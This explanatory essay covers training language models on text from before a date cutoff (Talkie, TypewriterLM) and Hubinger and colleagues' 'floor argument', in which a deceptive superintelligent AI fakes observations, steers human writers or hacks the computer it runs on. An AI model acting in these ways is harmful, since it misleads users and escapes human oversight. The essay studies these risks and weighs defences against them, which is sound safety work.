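A malign superintelligence could get humans to write what it wants, an objection that Hubinger and colleagues consider perhaps the most serious. In a harmless everyday version, a student retells a chatbot's explanation in her own words, which pass any filter.

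An early enough cutoff avoids the last two problems, because no AI system existed yet to write text or influence human writers. The first problem remains, since some later text may get through. Filtering, unlike an early cutoff, lets the model learn from recent research, such as a fluoride trial published in 2024.

### Two models of the early twentieth century

Several groups have trained language models only on historical text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these "vintage" language models in *Introducing talkie*. They trained their own 13-billion-parameter model, Talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States.

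To measure how much the cutoff hurts performance, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation on recent web text. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Some of the test questions were about things nobody knew in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

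Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from the subjects that old texts cover and from bad transcription. Pages from 1930 exist on paper, so a program has to turn scans into text, and older programs make many mistakes. In one sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Emerald City" became "Emerald Cit4". A model trained on ordinary scanned text reached only 30 percent of the performance of one trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Better transcription may therefore recover a good part of the performance lost to an early cutoff.

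TypewriterLM's training text ends even earlier. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Because they had so little text, they went through the collection about two and a half times. They compared the model with others on two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a description of everyday events. Guessing would score about 25 percent on each.

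| Base model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but does only about as well on HellaSwag. The models in the table also differ in amount of text and in many other ways, so the table is more useful as a list of available models than as a measure of how much a cutoff hurts performance. The comparison between Talkie and its twin is better evidence of that.

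The tests also favour modern models because they are written in modern English. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and had a chatbot rewrite them in the style of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Talkie scored 52.3 on the rewritten questions, nearly as much as Qwen3-4B. On this test at least, much of a vintage model's apparent weakness was unfamiliarity with modern English.

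Both models are still far less capable than current ones. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a larger model, at about the level of GPT-3, and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they thought would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### How later text gets in

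Temporal leakage is text or knowledge from after the cutoff that enters the training data all the same. Talkie shows that it is hard to prevent. Levine and colleagues built a classifier that looked for anachronistic phrases and removed the documents that contained them. The finished model nevertheless knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also print an answer that names Franklin Roosevelt as president from 1933 and lists laws of his New Deal. (Their text attributes this knowledge to an earlier version with 7 billion parameters, though the caption names the final model.)

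Wrong dates often let later text into the training data. Library catalogues often date a periodical by the year it began, so a filter with a 1913 cutoff accepts every volume of a series that started in 1880, including those published after 1913. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the filter had accepted later volumes of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

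Where books have no publication dates, the errors can be worse. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted to train a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 and at first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection had almost no text from after 1644 but still contained twentieth-century works. Given a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, the model produced the next one, which began in 1851.

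Even a correctly dated book may contain text that was added later. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a book from 1925 with a new preface in its 1960 edition. Footnotes are harder to spot, especially if the editor imitates the original style. After a thorough cleaning, Liu still found 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a single medical classic. Translations cause the same problem, because a catalogue may list the date of the original. In a collection meant to end in 1918, Kocur found 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s.

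Libraries and scanning companies add their own text to old books, such as ownership stamps, donors' names and catalogue numbers. Luo and colleagues removed this text where they could, and mention an earlier vintage model that still writes "Digitized by Google". These additions contain few facts about later events, but they associate old books with their modern owners. Newer transcription programs are a more serious risk because they are language models, and Levine and colleagues found that they tend to invent modern facts while transcribing old pages.

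Post-training can undo a cutoff, because there are no chatbot conversations from 1930 to use as examples. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate Talkie's answers, and used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 to polish them. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, and allowed only answers whose words all appeared in a source document from before the cutoff, apart from common words such as "the". Anyone who wants a document rather than a conversation can avoid the problem by using the base model.

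How much a leak matters depends on the purpose. A historian studying what people expected in 1913 can't use a page from 1919, but the page is harmless if the goal is to exclude AI authors, because a human wrote it. A document in Talkie's collection would have to be misdated by about ninety years for an AI system to have written it. The leaks that matter for excluding AI authors are introductions to recent e-books, output from modern transcription programs, and modern chatbots' answers in the tuning data, and a test about Roosevelt would miss most of them.

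### Testing a cutoff

Asking the model for its cutoff date doesn't help. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that David Duvenaud, one of Talkie's makers, said the model can't work out its own cutoff. The verb-tense check described under date stamps gives a better estimate of the year in which most of the text ends, but a few thousand leaked pages would hardly change that estimate.

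The training text can be searched for words that nobody could have written before the cutoff. These need to be different from the words used to clean the text, as Liu shows. Searching for the same words again found almost nothing, which showed only that the cleaning program had run. Searching for new words found prefaces from the 1840s and at least four entire books that appeared to have been written after the cutoff. False alarms are also common. Kocur found a 1908 loan with repayments due until 1968, and a scanning error that turned 1289 into 1989.

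Tests of the finished model usually measure surprise:

surprise = −log₂ p(text) / length of the text in bytes

Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events dated 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and computed the probability that language models assign to a short description of each. Lower probability means higher surprise, measured in bits per byte. TypewriterLM's average surprise was 1.24 for events up to its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, and Talkie's rose from 1.14 to 1.61. A modern model's surprise stayed roughly level across the three centuries, so the rise isn't simply due to descriptions of recent events being harder to predict.

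A rise in surprise at the cutoff date shows that most of the later text is missing, but some may remain. Liu tested this with annals that historians compiled after 1840. He divided the vintage model's surprise by a modern model's, and the ratio was 38 percent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. Comparisons between modern models showed almost no difference. But the rise was gradual and began decades before 1840. The court chronicles that made up most of the late material in the training text ended in 1820, so the test measured how well the sources covered each year. None of Liu's tests of the model detected the later text that he knew was still in the collection.

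Luo and colleagues used a recall test to look for individual leaks. They asked the models about 1,744 of the events, and another language model judged the answers. A strict pass required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while a relaxed pass didn't require the year.

| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict | Relaxed | Events after the cutoff, strict | Relaxed |
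|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, post-trained on 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, post-trained | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The low figures on the right are only weak evidence that no text about later events leaked into the training data, because most of the models also scored low on the left, on events that their training text probably covered. Dividing the right-hand rate by the left-hand rate gives a rough correction. If Talkie recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, its 0.9 percent means that the training text covers about 1.7 percent of the later events (0.9/53.3). For the base version of TypewriterLM, the same calculation gives 6.6 percent, though lucky guesses may account for some of that.

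The strict test can also miss real leaks. The sample answer about Roosevelt gives the wrong year for two of the three laws and ends his presidency eight years early. No one could have written that answer in 1930, but a judge who insists on correct dates might not count it as a leak.

Base models are bad at answering questions, so it would be better to test the cutoff with unfinished sentences. If the cutoff is 1930, for example, you could compare the probability of "Roosevelt" after "In 1936 the President of the United States was" with the probabilities of other politicians who were prominent in 1930. To check for AI-written text, you could search the training text for stock phrases of early chatbots, such as "as an AI language model", and then have people label samples from this model and an ordinary base model without knowing which is which. If they find as many chatbot-like samples from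 both, either the cutoff has failed or they are mistaking dull human prose for chatbot text.

### Comparing 1913, 1930 and 2022

A 1913 cutoff is no better than a 1930 cutoff at excluding AI authors, since both dates came before the first electronic computers. The later cutoff gives the model another 17 years of knowledge. Talkie's training text is nearly five times as large as TypewriterLM's, but mostly because Talkie draws on more kinds of sources.

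Neither model could write the fluoride review. No town added fluoride to its water until 1945, so their training text could not describe what happens when a town stops. In 1930 dentists knew that children in some towns had stained teeth and suspected the water, but nobody had yet identified fluoride as the cause. A model with a 1930 cutoff might write a sincere and careful article about those stains, which would interest a historian but would not help a town council decide whether to stop adding fluoride.

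A cutoff shortly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 loses much less. Economists already build models with recent cutoffs, but they do so to keep later events out of the training data. A modern model used to "forecast" the share prices of 2008 from the news of 2007 may reproduce what its training data said about 2008. A family of models with one cutoff per year avoids this, because the 2007 model is trained on nothing written after 2007. Luo and colleagues describe such families, with cutoffs between 2000 and 2024 and up to 4 billion parameters. Kocur mentions two such families: ChronoGPT, with yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT, twelve very small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022.

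The yearly families could also show how much AI text has changed the set of authors. One could give the same opening to the 2021 and 2024 versions of a model, generate 200 continuations from each, and label blind which ones read like a chatbot's. If the 2024 version produced more of these, the newer training text could be the cause, although the versions would also differ in other ways.

*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough measure of how much text a recent cutoff excludes. The paper sorts a sample of 100 billion tokens of educational web text by the date a program saved each page. About 90 percent came from 2013 to 2022, and 10 percent from 2023 and 2024. A developer in late 2026 who used a cutoff at the end of 2022 would lose more than that 10 percent, because the sample ends in 2024.

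They also trained a separate model with 480 million parameters on each two-year slice. The six models averaged 47.8 percent on eight standard tests, compared with 52.5 percent for a model trained on the whole sample. But each slice contained only 9 to 25 percent of the text, so much of this gap probably comes from having less training text. A cutoff that keeps 90 percent of the text should lower scores on tests of general ability far less, though the model would have no information for answering questions about later events.

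Recent cutoffs are also easier to enforce. The date a web page was saved is a poor guide to when it was written, but as Faro and colleagues note, it does rule out later text. A page saved in 2021 can't contain a sentence from 2023, whatever date its owner puts on it. For a scanned book, the developer has to trust the date in a catalogue. Kocur found 13 scans from a collection that holds modern copyrighted editions, and the catalogue's date field had flagged none of them.

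The margin for error is much smaller, however, because getting a page's date wrong by one year can let in chatbot text. Language models had also written some web pages before ChatGPT, and spam programs and automatic translation are older still. A cutoff at the end of 2021 leaves more room for error but loses one more year of knowledge.

Training a new model may not be necessary. Meta gives September 2022 as the cutoff for Llama 2's pretraining text, and anyone can download the base version. It is weaker than current models, but a prompt writer can use it to check whether a persistent chatbot tone comes from the prompt or from the model's training text.

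A cutoff also makes it safer to put later findings into the prompt. In an ordinary model, mentioning a 2024 trial in a prompt dated 2019 points to authors from after 2019, including AI systems. Training text that ends in 2021 contains nothing by authors who could have known about the trial. The prompt should still leave out the year 2024, which would cause the same problem in that model as any other future date. Without the year, the trial is just one that the training text doesn't mention.

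### Careful and careless authors from the same year

A cutoff removes authors only by date, so it keeps careless people, marketers and satirists, who have written in every year. In the made-up fluoride example, a cutoff that removes every AI system raises the target authors' share exactly as much as a perfect date stamp would. Without other cues, it still leaves more than twenty careless humans for every target author. The cutoff's advantage over the date stamp is that later wording in the prompt can't bring the AI systems back.

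An old collection may contain a better mix of authors than the web, depending on its sources. Library books make up more than 99 percent of TypewriterLM's training text, and most of them had to satisfy a publisher. The papers of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, make up 0.13 percent. Talkie's text includes newspapers, which in the 1920s carried advertisements for radium water as a health drink.

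The Decoder reports that Talkie, when asked to describe the world in 2026, predicted that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days. In 1930, fast liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five. A single answer from a post-trained version is weak evidence, but a careful author of the time would have checked how long the crossing took.

Careful authors of the past also made mistakes that more care would not have prevented. Some of the doctors who blamed beriberi on a fungus were competent researchers who reported what they believed. A model that imitates them perfectly will repeat their mistake with the same confidence, so a reader has to check its claims against what people have learned since.

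The other methods are therefore still necessary, but an early cutoff changes which cues work. Statisticians introduced the confidence interval in the 1930s, and journals began to ask for an ethics committee's approval decades later, so neither would match any author in the training data of a model with a 1930 cutoff. Its prompt needs signs of care from the period, such as a table of every measurement, a description of the instruments, or a note that a Fellow of the Royal Society communicated the paper for an author who wasn't a Fellow. As with other cues, the best way to find them is to read a few dozen papers from the right decade and count which features the careful ones share.

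## When the prompt asks for more than a human would write

The cues described so far favour careful humans over other authors who could have written the same opening. They stop working when the prompt presents work that hardly any human could have produced. A model that predicts well will then write as whoever could have done the work, which is increasingly an AI system.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with chess. In 1990, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong game was that exceptional people had played it. By 2022, a strong enough game almost certainly came from a machine. Machines had become better than people, and they also played many more of the recorded games. With made-up numbers:

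| | 1990 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' share of recorded games | 0.1% | 10% |
| Machine games this strong | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Human games this strong | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Probability that a machine played such a game | 0.01% | 99.8% |

A mediocre game from 2022 would still most likely have been played by two people. Similarly, a prompt for a competent review of water fluoridation describes a text that many people could have written, but a prompt for a breakthrough describes one that few could have.

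### AI-written mathematics in 2026

Mathematics may now be where chess was in 2022. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model. One manuscript claims to prove a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a human would get an "instant Fields Medal" for this result.

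Before 2026, a prompt that opened with this theorem would have suggested that its author was a brilliant human, a crank or a novelist. The manuscripts are now on GitHub, a public site that developers often use for training text, so later base models will probably be trained on text that attributes the theorem to an AI. What a prompt implies about its author can change quickly. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model on 28 August, and by 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

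The prose here is often poor, so it is the result that points to an AI author. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. A prompt can therefore ask for good writing, as long as it doesn't ask for results that people couldn't achieve.

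It isn't always clear which achievements those are. Scientific American reports that the key step in one result by GPT-6 Astra combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper, which a patient human could have done. Once a machine's result is public, people write surveys and lecture notes about it, so a prompt can ask for a human's explanation of the theorem without implying that a human discovered it.

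### The floor argument

An ordinary AI author is a nuisance to someone who wants a human one. Hubinger and colleagues are more worried about a powerful AI that wants to mislead its readers. The training documents need not contain anything by such an AI. The model only has to give some probability to its existence, and an improbable prompt can then make it the most likely author. The argument goes like this:

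1. A prompt presents an observation, such as a published solution to the alignment problem, and the model infers what must have happened earlier to produce it. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, if you learn that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is probably there already.
2. Humans could have produced the observation by ordinary means, with probability p.
3. Alternatively, a powerful deceptive AI already exists and faked it. The model gives probability q to the existence of such an AI.
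4. Suppose this AI can fake any observation, and knows which ones people will put in their prompts. If it exists, it will almost certainly produce this one.
5. The AI's share of the probability is then q / (p + q).

The formula leaves out a factor of 1 − q on the human side, which makes no difference when q is small. With q at one in a million, the shares are:

| Probability by human means (p) | AI's share |
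|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 91% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured q for any model. The AI's share can't fall below about q. Adding reassuring details to the prompt doesn't help, because the AI could fake those too, and each detail makes the human explanation a little less probable. Training only on older text helps by lowering q, since such an AI was less likely when that text was written.

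The fourth step is the most doubtful. If the AI would produce the observation only one time in a thousand, its share in the last row falls from 91 to 1 percent. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the floor is lower in that case. The assumption is especially hard to justify if p and q are the probabilities of the prompt's exact words, because any particular page of prose is extremely improbable, whether a human or an AI wrote it, unless the AI knew the page in advance. It makes more sense to read p as the probability of the event the page describes.

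A footnote in their paper gives a reason why p may not be so small. A model given an astonishingly good piece of alignment research could infer that the research comes from a world where the whole field is further along, which would make it less surprising. This would limit how improbable the human explanation can get and how strange the model's predictions become.

The model's own probability estimates are also the ones that matter. A prompt writer might think an event fairly likely when the model, with a better understanding of politics, assigns it almost no probability. For predictions about the future, the prompt writer could ask the model for its probabilities beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues think this would be much harder for an altered version of the present.

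### Asking for less

The simplest response is to request only work that people could plausibly have done. Hubinger and colleagues recommend writing a list of prompts that describe increasingly unlikely achievements, measuring the quality of the output at each step, and stopping when it no longer improves. Beyond that point, a more ambitious prompt makes the model more likely to write as an AI author would, without improving the output.

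For the fluoride review, the list could look like this, with made-up scores for the share of 500 claims that hold up when a person checks them:

| The prompt presents | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| A review | 70% |
| A review based on five databases | 78% |
| A review that settled a dispute between two health agencies | 79% |
| The review that ended all disagreement about fluoride | 77% |

The second prompt is the one to use. It scores 8 points higher than the first, which is more than the margin of error, while the differences among the last three prompts are within that margin. The score has to measure correctness, because a grander prompt might make the text more impressive without making it more accurate.

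Asking only for what a human would write limits what a model can contribute. If nobody alive could do a task, a model that predicts present-day people won't do it either, even if it has the ability. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning can raise the safe limit from what a typical human would do to what the best conceivable group of humans could do. They consider anything beyond that essentially impossible to get safely by conditioning alone.

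OpenAI instead sought mathematical results by directly instructing its model to solve problems, with no human author to imitate. thezvi reports that the company tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which told the model that even if a problem was "open", "the intention is that you should resolve it". Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* adds that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland would treat claims of success with a single prompt and a single agent as unverified until other people can repeat them. Still, the release suggests that direct instructions are a more promising way to get superhuman work than imitating a human, though the user then has to trust the AI system or check its work.

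### Splitting the task into plausible parts

A task that no human would complete may consist of parts that many people could do. Suppose a research project has ten independent parts, and humans have a 1 in 10 chance of completing each in the time the prompt allows. The chance of completing all ten is 1 in 10 billion. If q is one in a million and the prompt presents the whole project as finished, the probability that the AI wrote it is 99.99 percent. If the prompt covers a single part, the probability is 0.001 percent, which adds up to only 0.01 percent over ten such prompts.

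This works only if each run starts from an ordinary situation. Hubinger and colleagues note that a year of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Pasting each part's result into the next prompt recreates this problem, because each prompt then presents all the work finished so far. By the time a prompt contains six parts, their joint probability is one in a million, and the probability that an AI wrote them is 50 percent. With seven parts, it is 91 percent.

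This problem arises when good results accumulate too quickly, unlike the drift described earlier, which comes from flaws building up in the model's own text. Hubinger and colleagues note that the model may eventually infer, correctly, that a predictive model like itself did the earlier work. They consider this dangerous too, because the predictor it infers need not be a safe one.

Research is hard to split into independent parts because one result usually determines the next question. Hubinger and colleagues are therefore pessimistic about most schemes in which one run builds on another. A person could use a separate run to look for good ways to divide the problem, since a human could more plausibly divide it than solve it.

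### Many runs and correlated failures

Running many separate prompts has its own risk. If each run independently has a 0.1 percent chance of imitating a deceptive AI, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

The runs may not be independent, however. If the model's predictions effectively treat the existence of such AIs as a settled question, and only the user is unsure, then either all the runs imitate a deceptive AI or none do. The user's risk stays at 0.1 percent even after 1,000 runs. If the predictions leave the question open, the runs can differ, and the risk grows with each one.

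Hubinger and colleagues also consider comparing several runs and taking the majority's answer. Suppose each run has a 10 percent chance of a deceptive author. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three out of five runs have one is 0.9 percent. If all the runs fail together, the chance stays at 10 percent. Voting needs independent failures, while taking many samples is safer when failures are correlated. Voting also suits short answers better than essays, and it fails if generating a single bad output is already harmful, for instance because the imitated AI tries to hack the computer it runs on.

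For an ordinary literature review, one run that sounds like a chatbot does little harm, because the user can discard it. The calculation matters when a single misleading text could do serious damage before anyone notices.

### Worlds with less AI or safer AI

Another response is to write a prompt that describes circumstances in which powerful AI is unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues list a disaster that destroys chip factories, a sharp rise in the price of computing, a catastrophic solar flare and a long stagnation in AI research. Their most extreme example is a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to keep working for decades.

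These events could help by giving humans more time. Suppose people have a 1 in 10 million chance of solving a problem within a year, but a 1 in 10 chance of solving it in fifty years without AI. A prompt that describes an event with a 1 in 100 chance of providing those fifty years raises p, the probability that humans solve the problem, to 1 in 1,000. The probability that an existing AI wrote the solution then falls from 91 to 0.1 percent.

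News of a disaster can lower the probability that an AI wrote the text only so far, because an AI that already exists could fake the news. The method also requires the model to forecast fifty years of research, and the tests of future dates described earlier give little reason to expect that it can. Documents that describe life after a nuclear war are nearly all fiction, so a base model would probably continue such a prompt as fiction.

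A prompt could instead describe a world in which AI developers cooperate closely, test their systems thoroughly and use the safest known methods. This aims to make any AI author more trustworthy, not to make the author human. Hubinger and colleagues see it mainly as a backstop. Someone still has to know which methods are safe. If the prompt reports that a method succeeded but the model assigns no probability to that method working, the report becomes evidence of a mistake or manipulation.

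They point out that without a remedy like this, predicting the future is safe only if the future was going to be safe anyway. If deceptive AIs are likely to exist, an accurate forecast of what people will read in 2050 will include text those AIs wrote.

### Checking the work instead of the author

If a computer can verify every step of an answer, it may matter less who seems to have written it. Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only machine-checkable proofs but doubted that this would work, since very little useful output can be written as such proofs. They also expected the checks to have weaknesses, especially if people read the output.

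The mathematics released in 2026 supports both sides. Infobae reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. According to thezvi, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

But an earlier result shows that a checked proof can differ from the one in the paper. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reports that the result had passed a check in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study, led by Anders Hansen, that found the Lean proof does not match the paper's proof. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, but the check doesn't show that the paper's proof is correct.

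The fluoride review can't be written in Lean, so someone has to look up its sources, as with any other text from a base model.

### Does a model weigh such remote possibilities?

The floor argument requires a model to compare events with probabilities of around one in a million and to switch to a different author when that author becomes more likely. In the Alignment Forum comments on Hubinger and colleagues' post, a reader objected to an earlier step, the claim that a model infers the hidden causes of a text. He called the claim extremely strong and didn't expect it to be true. One of the post's authors replied that the model need not literally do this and that the description was only a way of thinking about the model.

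That reply supports the general account but makes the calculation less reliable. A model could treat a dry abstract as a sign of a researcher without having any estimate of whether a hidden superintelligence exists. Falck and colleagues found that models violate basic rules of Bayesian prediction even on simple data, and Laubrock's base models reacted too weakly when the share of AI text stated in the prompt changed from 20 to 80 percent. Models with these errors probably don't weigh a one-in-a-million chance correctly.

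Hubinger and colleagues reply to a related objection, that a model might represent only the author and not the wider world. Because what people write depends on their surroundings, the researchers expect a capable model to represent those too, but with less detail for distant parts of the world. A model could leave out an AI that secretly arranges what appears on the internet.

### Cranks and novelists

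Even a perfect Bayesian predictor might not infer that an AI wrote the text, because a prompt usually contains only a claim of success. Amateurs have announced many proofs of famous conjectures. Suppose people have published 500 wrong proofs of one conjecture for every correct one. If a title announces a proof of it, the predictor should then infer that the author is probably someone whose proof is wrong.

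The prompt could also be the start of a story. Let f be the probability that it is. If p is 1 in 10 million, q is 1 in a million and f is 1 in 10,000, fiction gets 98.9 percent of the probability, the AI 1 percent and a human researcher 0.1 percent. These numbers are also invented, but fiction is a less speculative explanation than the AI, because novelists exist and the superintelligence may not.

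A prompt writer can rule out cranks and novelists by adding evidence that the result is genuine, such as a journal's source label, detailed reviews or a successful check by computer. This favours careful humans when the text is an ordinary review. But when the result is extraordinary, cranks and novelists are the likely human writers, so ruling them out leaves an AI. For example, a prompt that presents a theorem far beyond earlier work, with a proof in Lean and a date of October 2026, almost describes OpenAI's manuscripts.

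The samples in the 2023 paper fit these objections better than they fit the floor argument. Neither prompt for a full solution to the alignment problem produced one, and the article credited to "an AI writer" was so bland that its quality gave no reason to think an AI wrote it.

### Whether anyone can tell which author a prompt implies

Critics also doubt that conditioning can compete with ordinary post-training. The advantage of conditioning depends on knowing which author the model infers from a prompt. If developers try many prompts and keep those with the best-looking output, they are selecting for results, much as reinforcement learning does, without learning any more about the inferred author.

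In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model with little information about Evan Hubinger reads that he has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area, and might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model with the information that he grew up there might infer an earthquake instead. The same prompt can therefore lead a weaker and a stronger model to different inferences, so testing it on one doesn't show that it works on the other.

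Another objection is that relying on conditioning alone would mean waiting for larger models to do what smaller, post-trained models can already do, and larger models are more dangerous. Supporters reply that companies will build the larger models anyway, so it is worth finding out in advance how those models' predictions could go wrong.

No published experiment seems to show a base model switching from a human to an AI author as the requested work gets better. Chess would allow an easy test, since game records usually name the players before the moves. Using games of increasing strength played after the model's training cutoff, you could compare the probability of the same moves under the names of two grandmasters and of two chess programs. If the programs' names raise the probability more, relative to the grandmasters' names, as the games get stronger, the model has linked exceptional quality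 to machines. For research, you could take a series of increasingly ambitious titles, generate 200 continuations of each, and have people label them blind as the work of a researcher, a crank, a novelist or an AI system.
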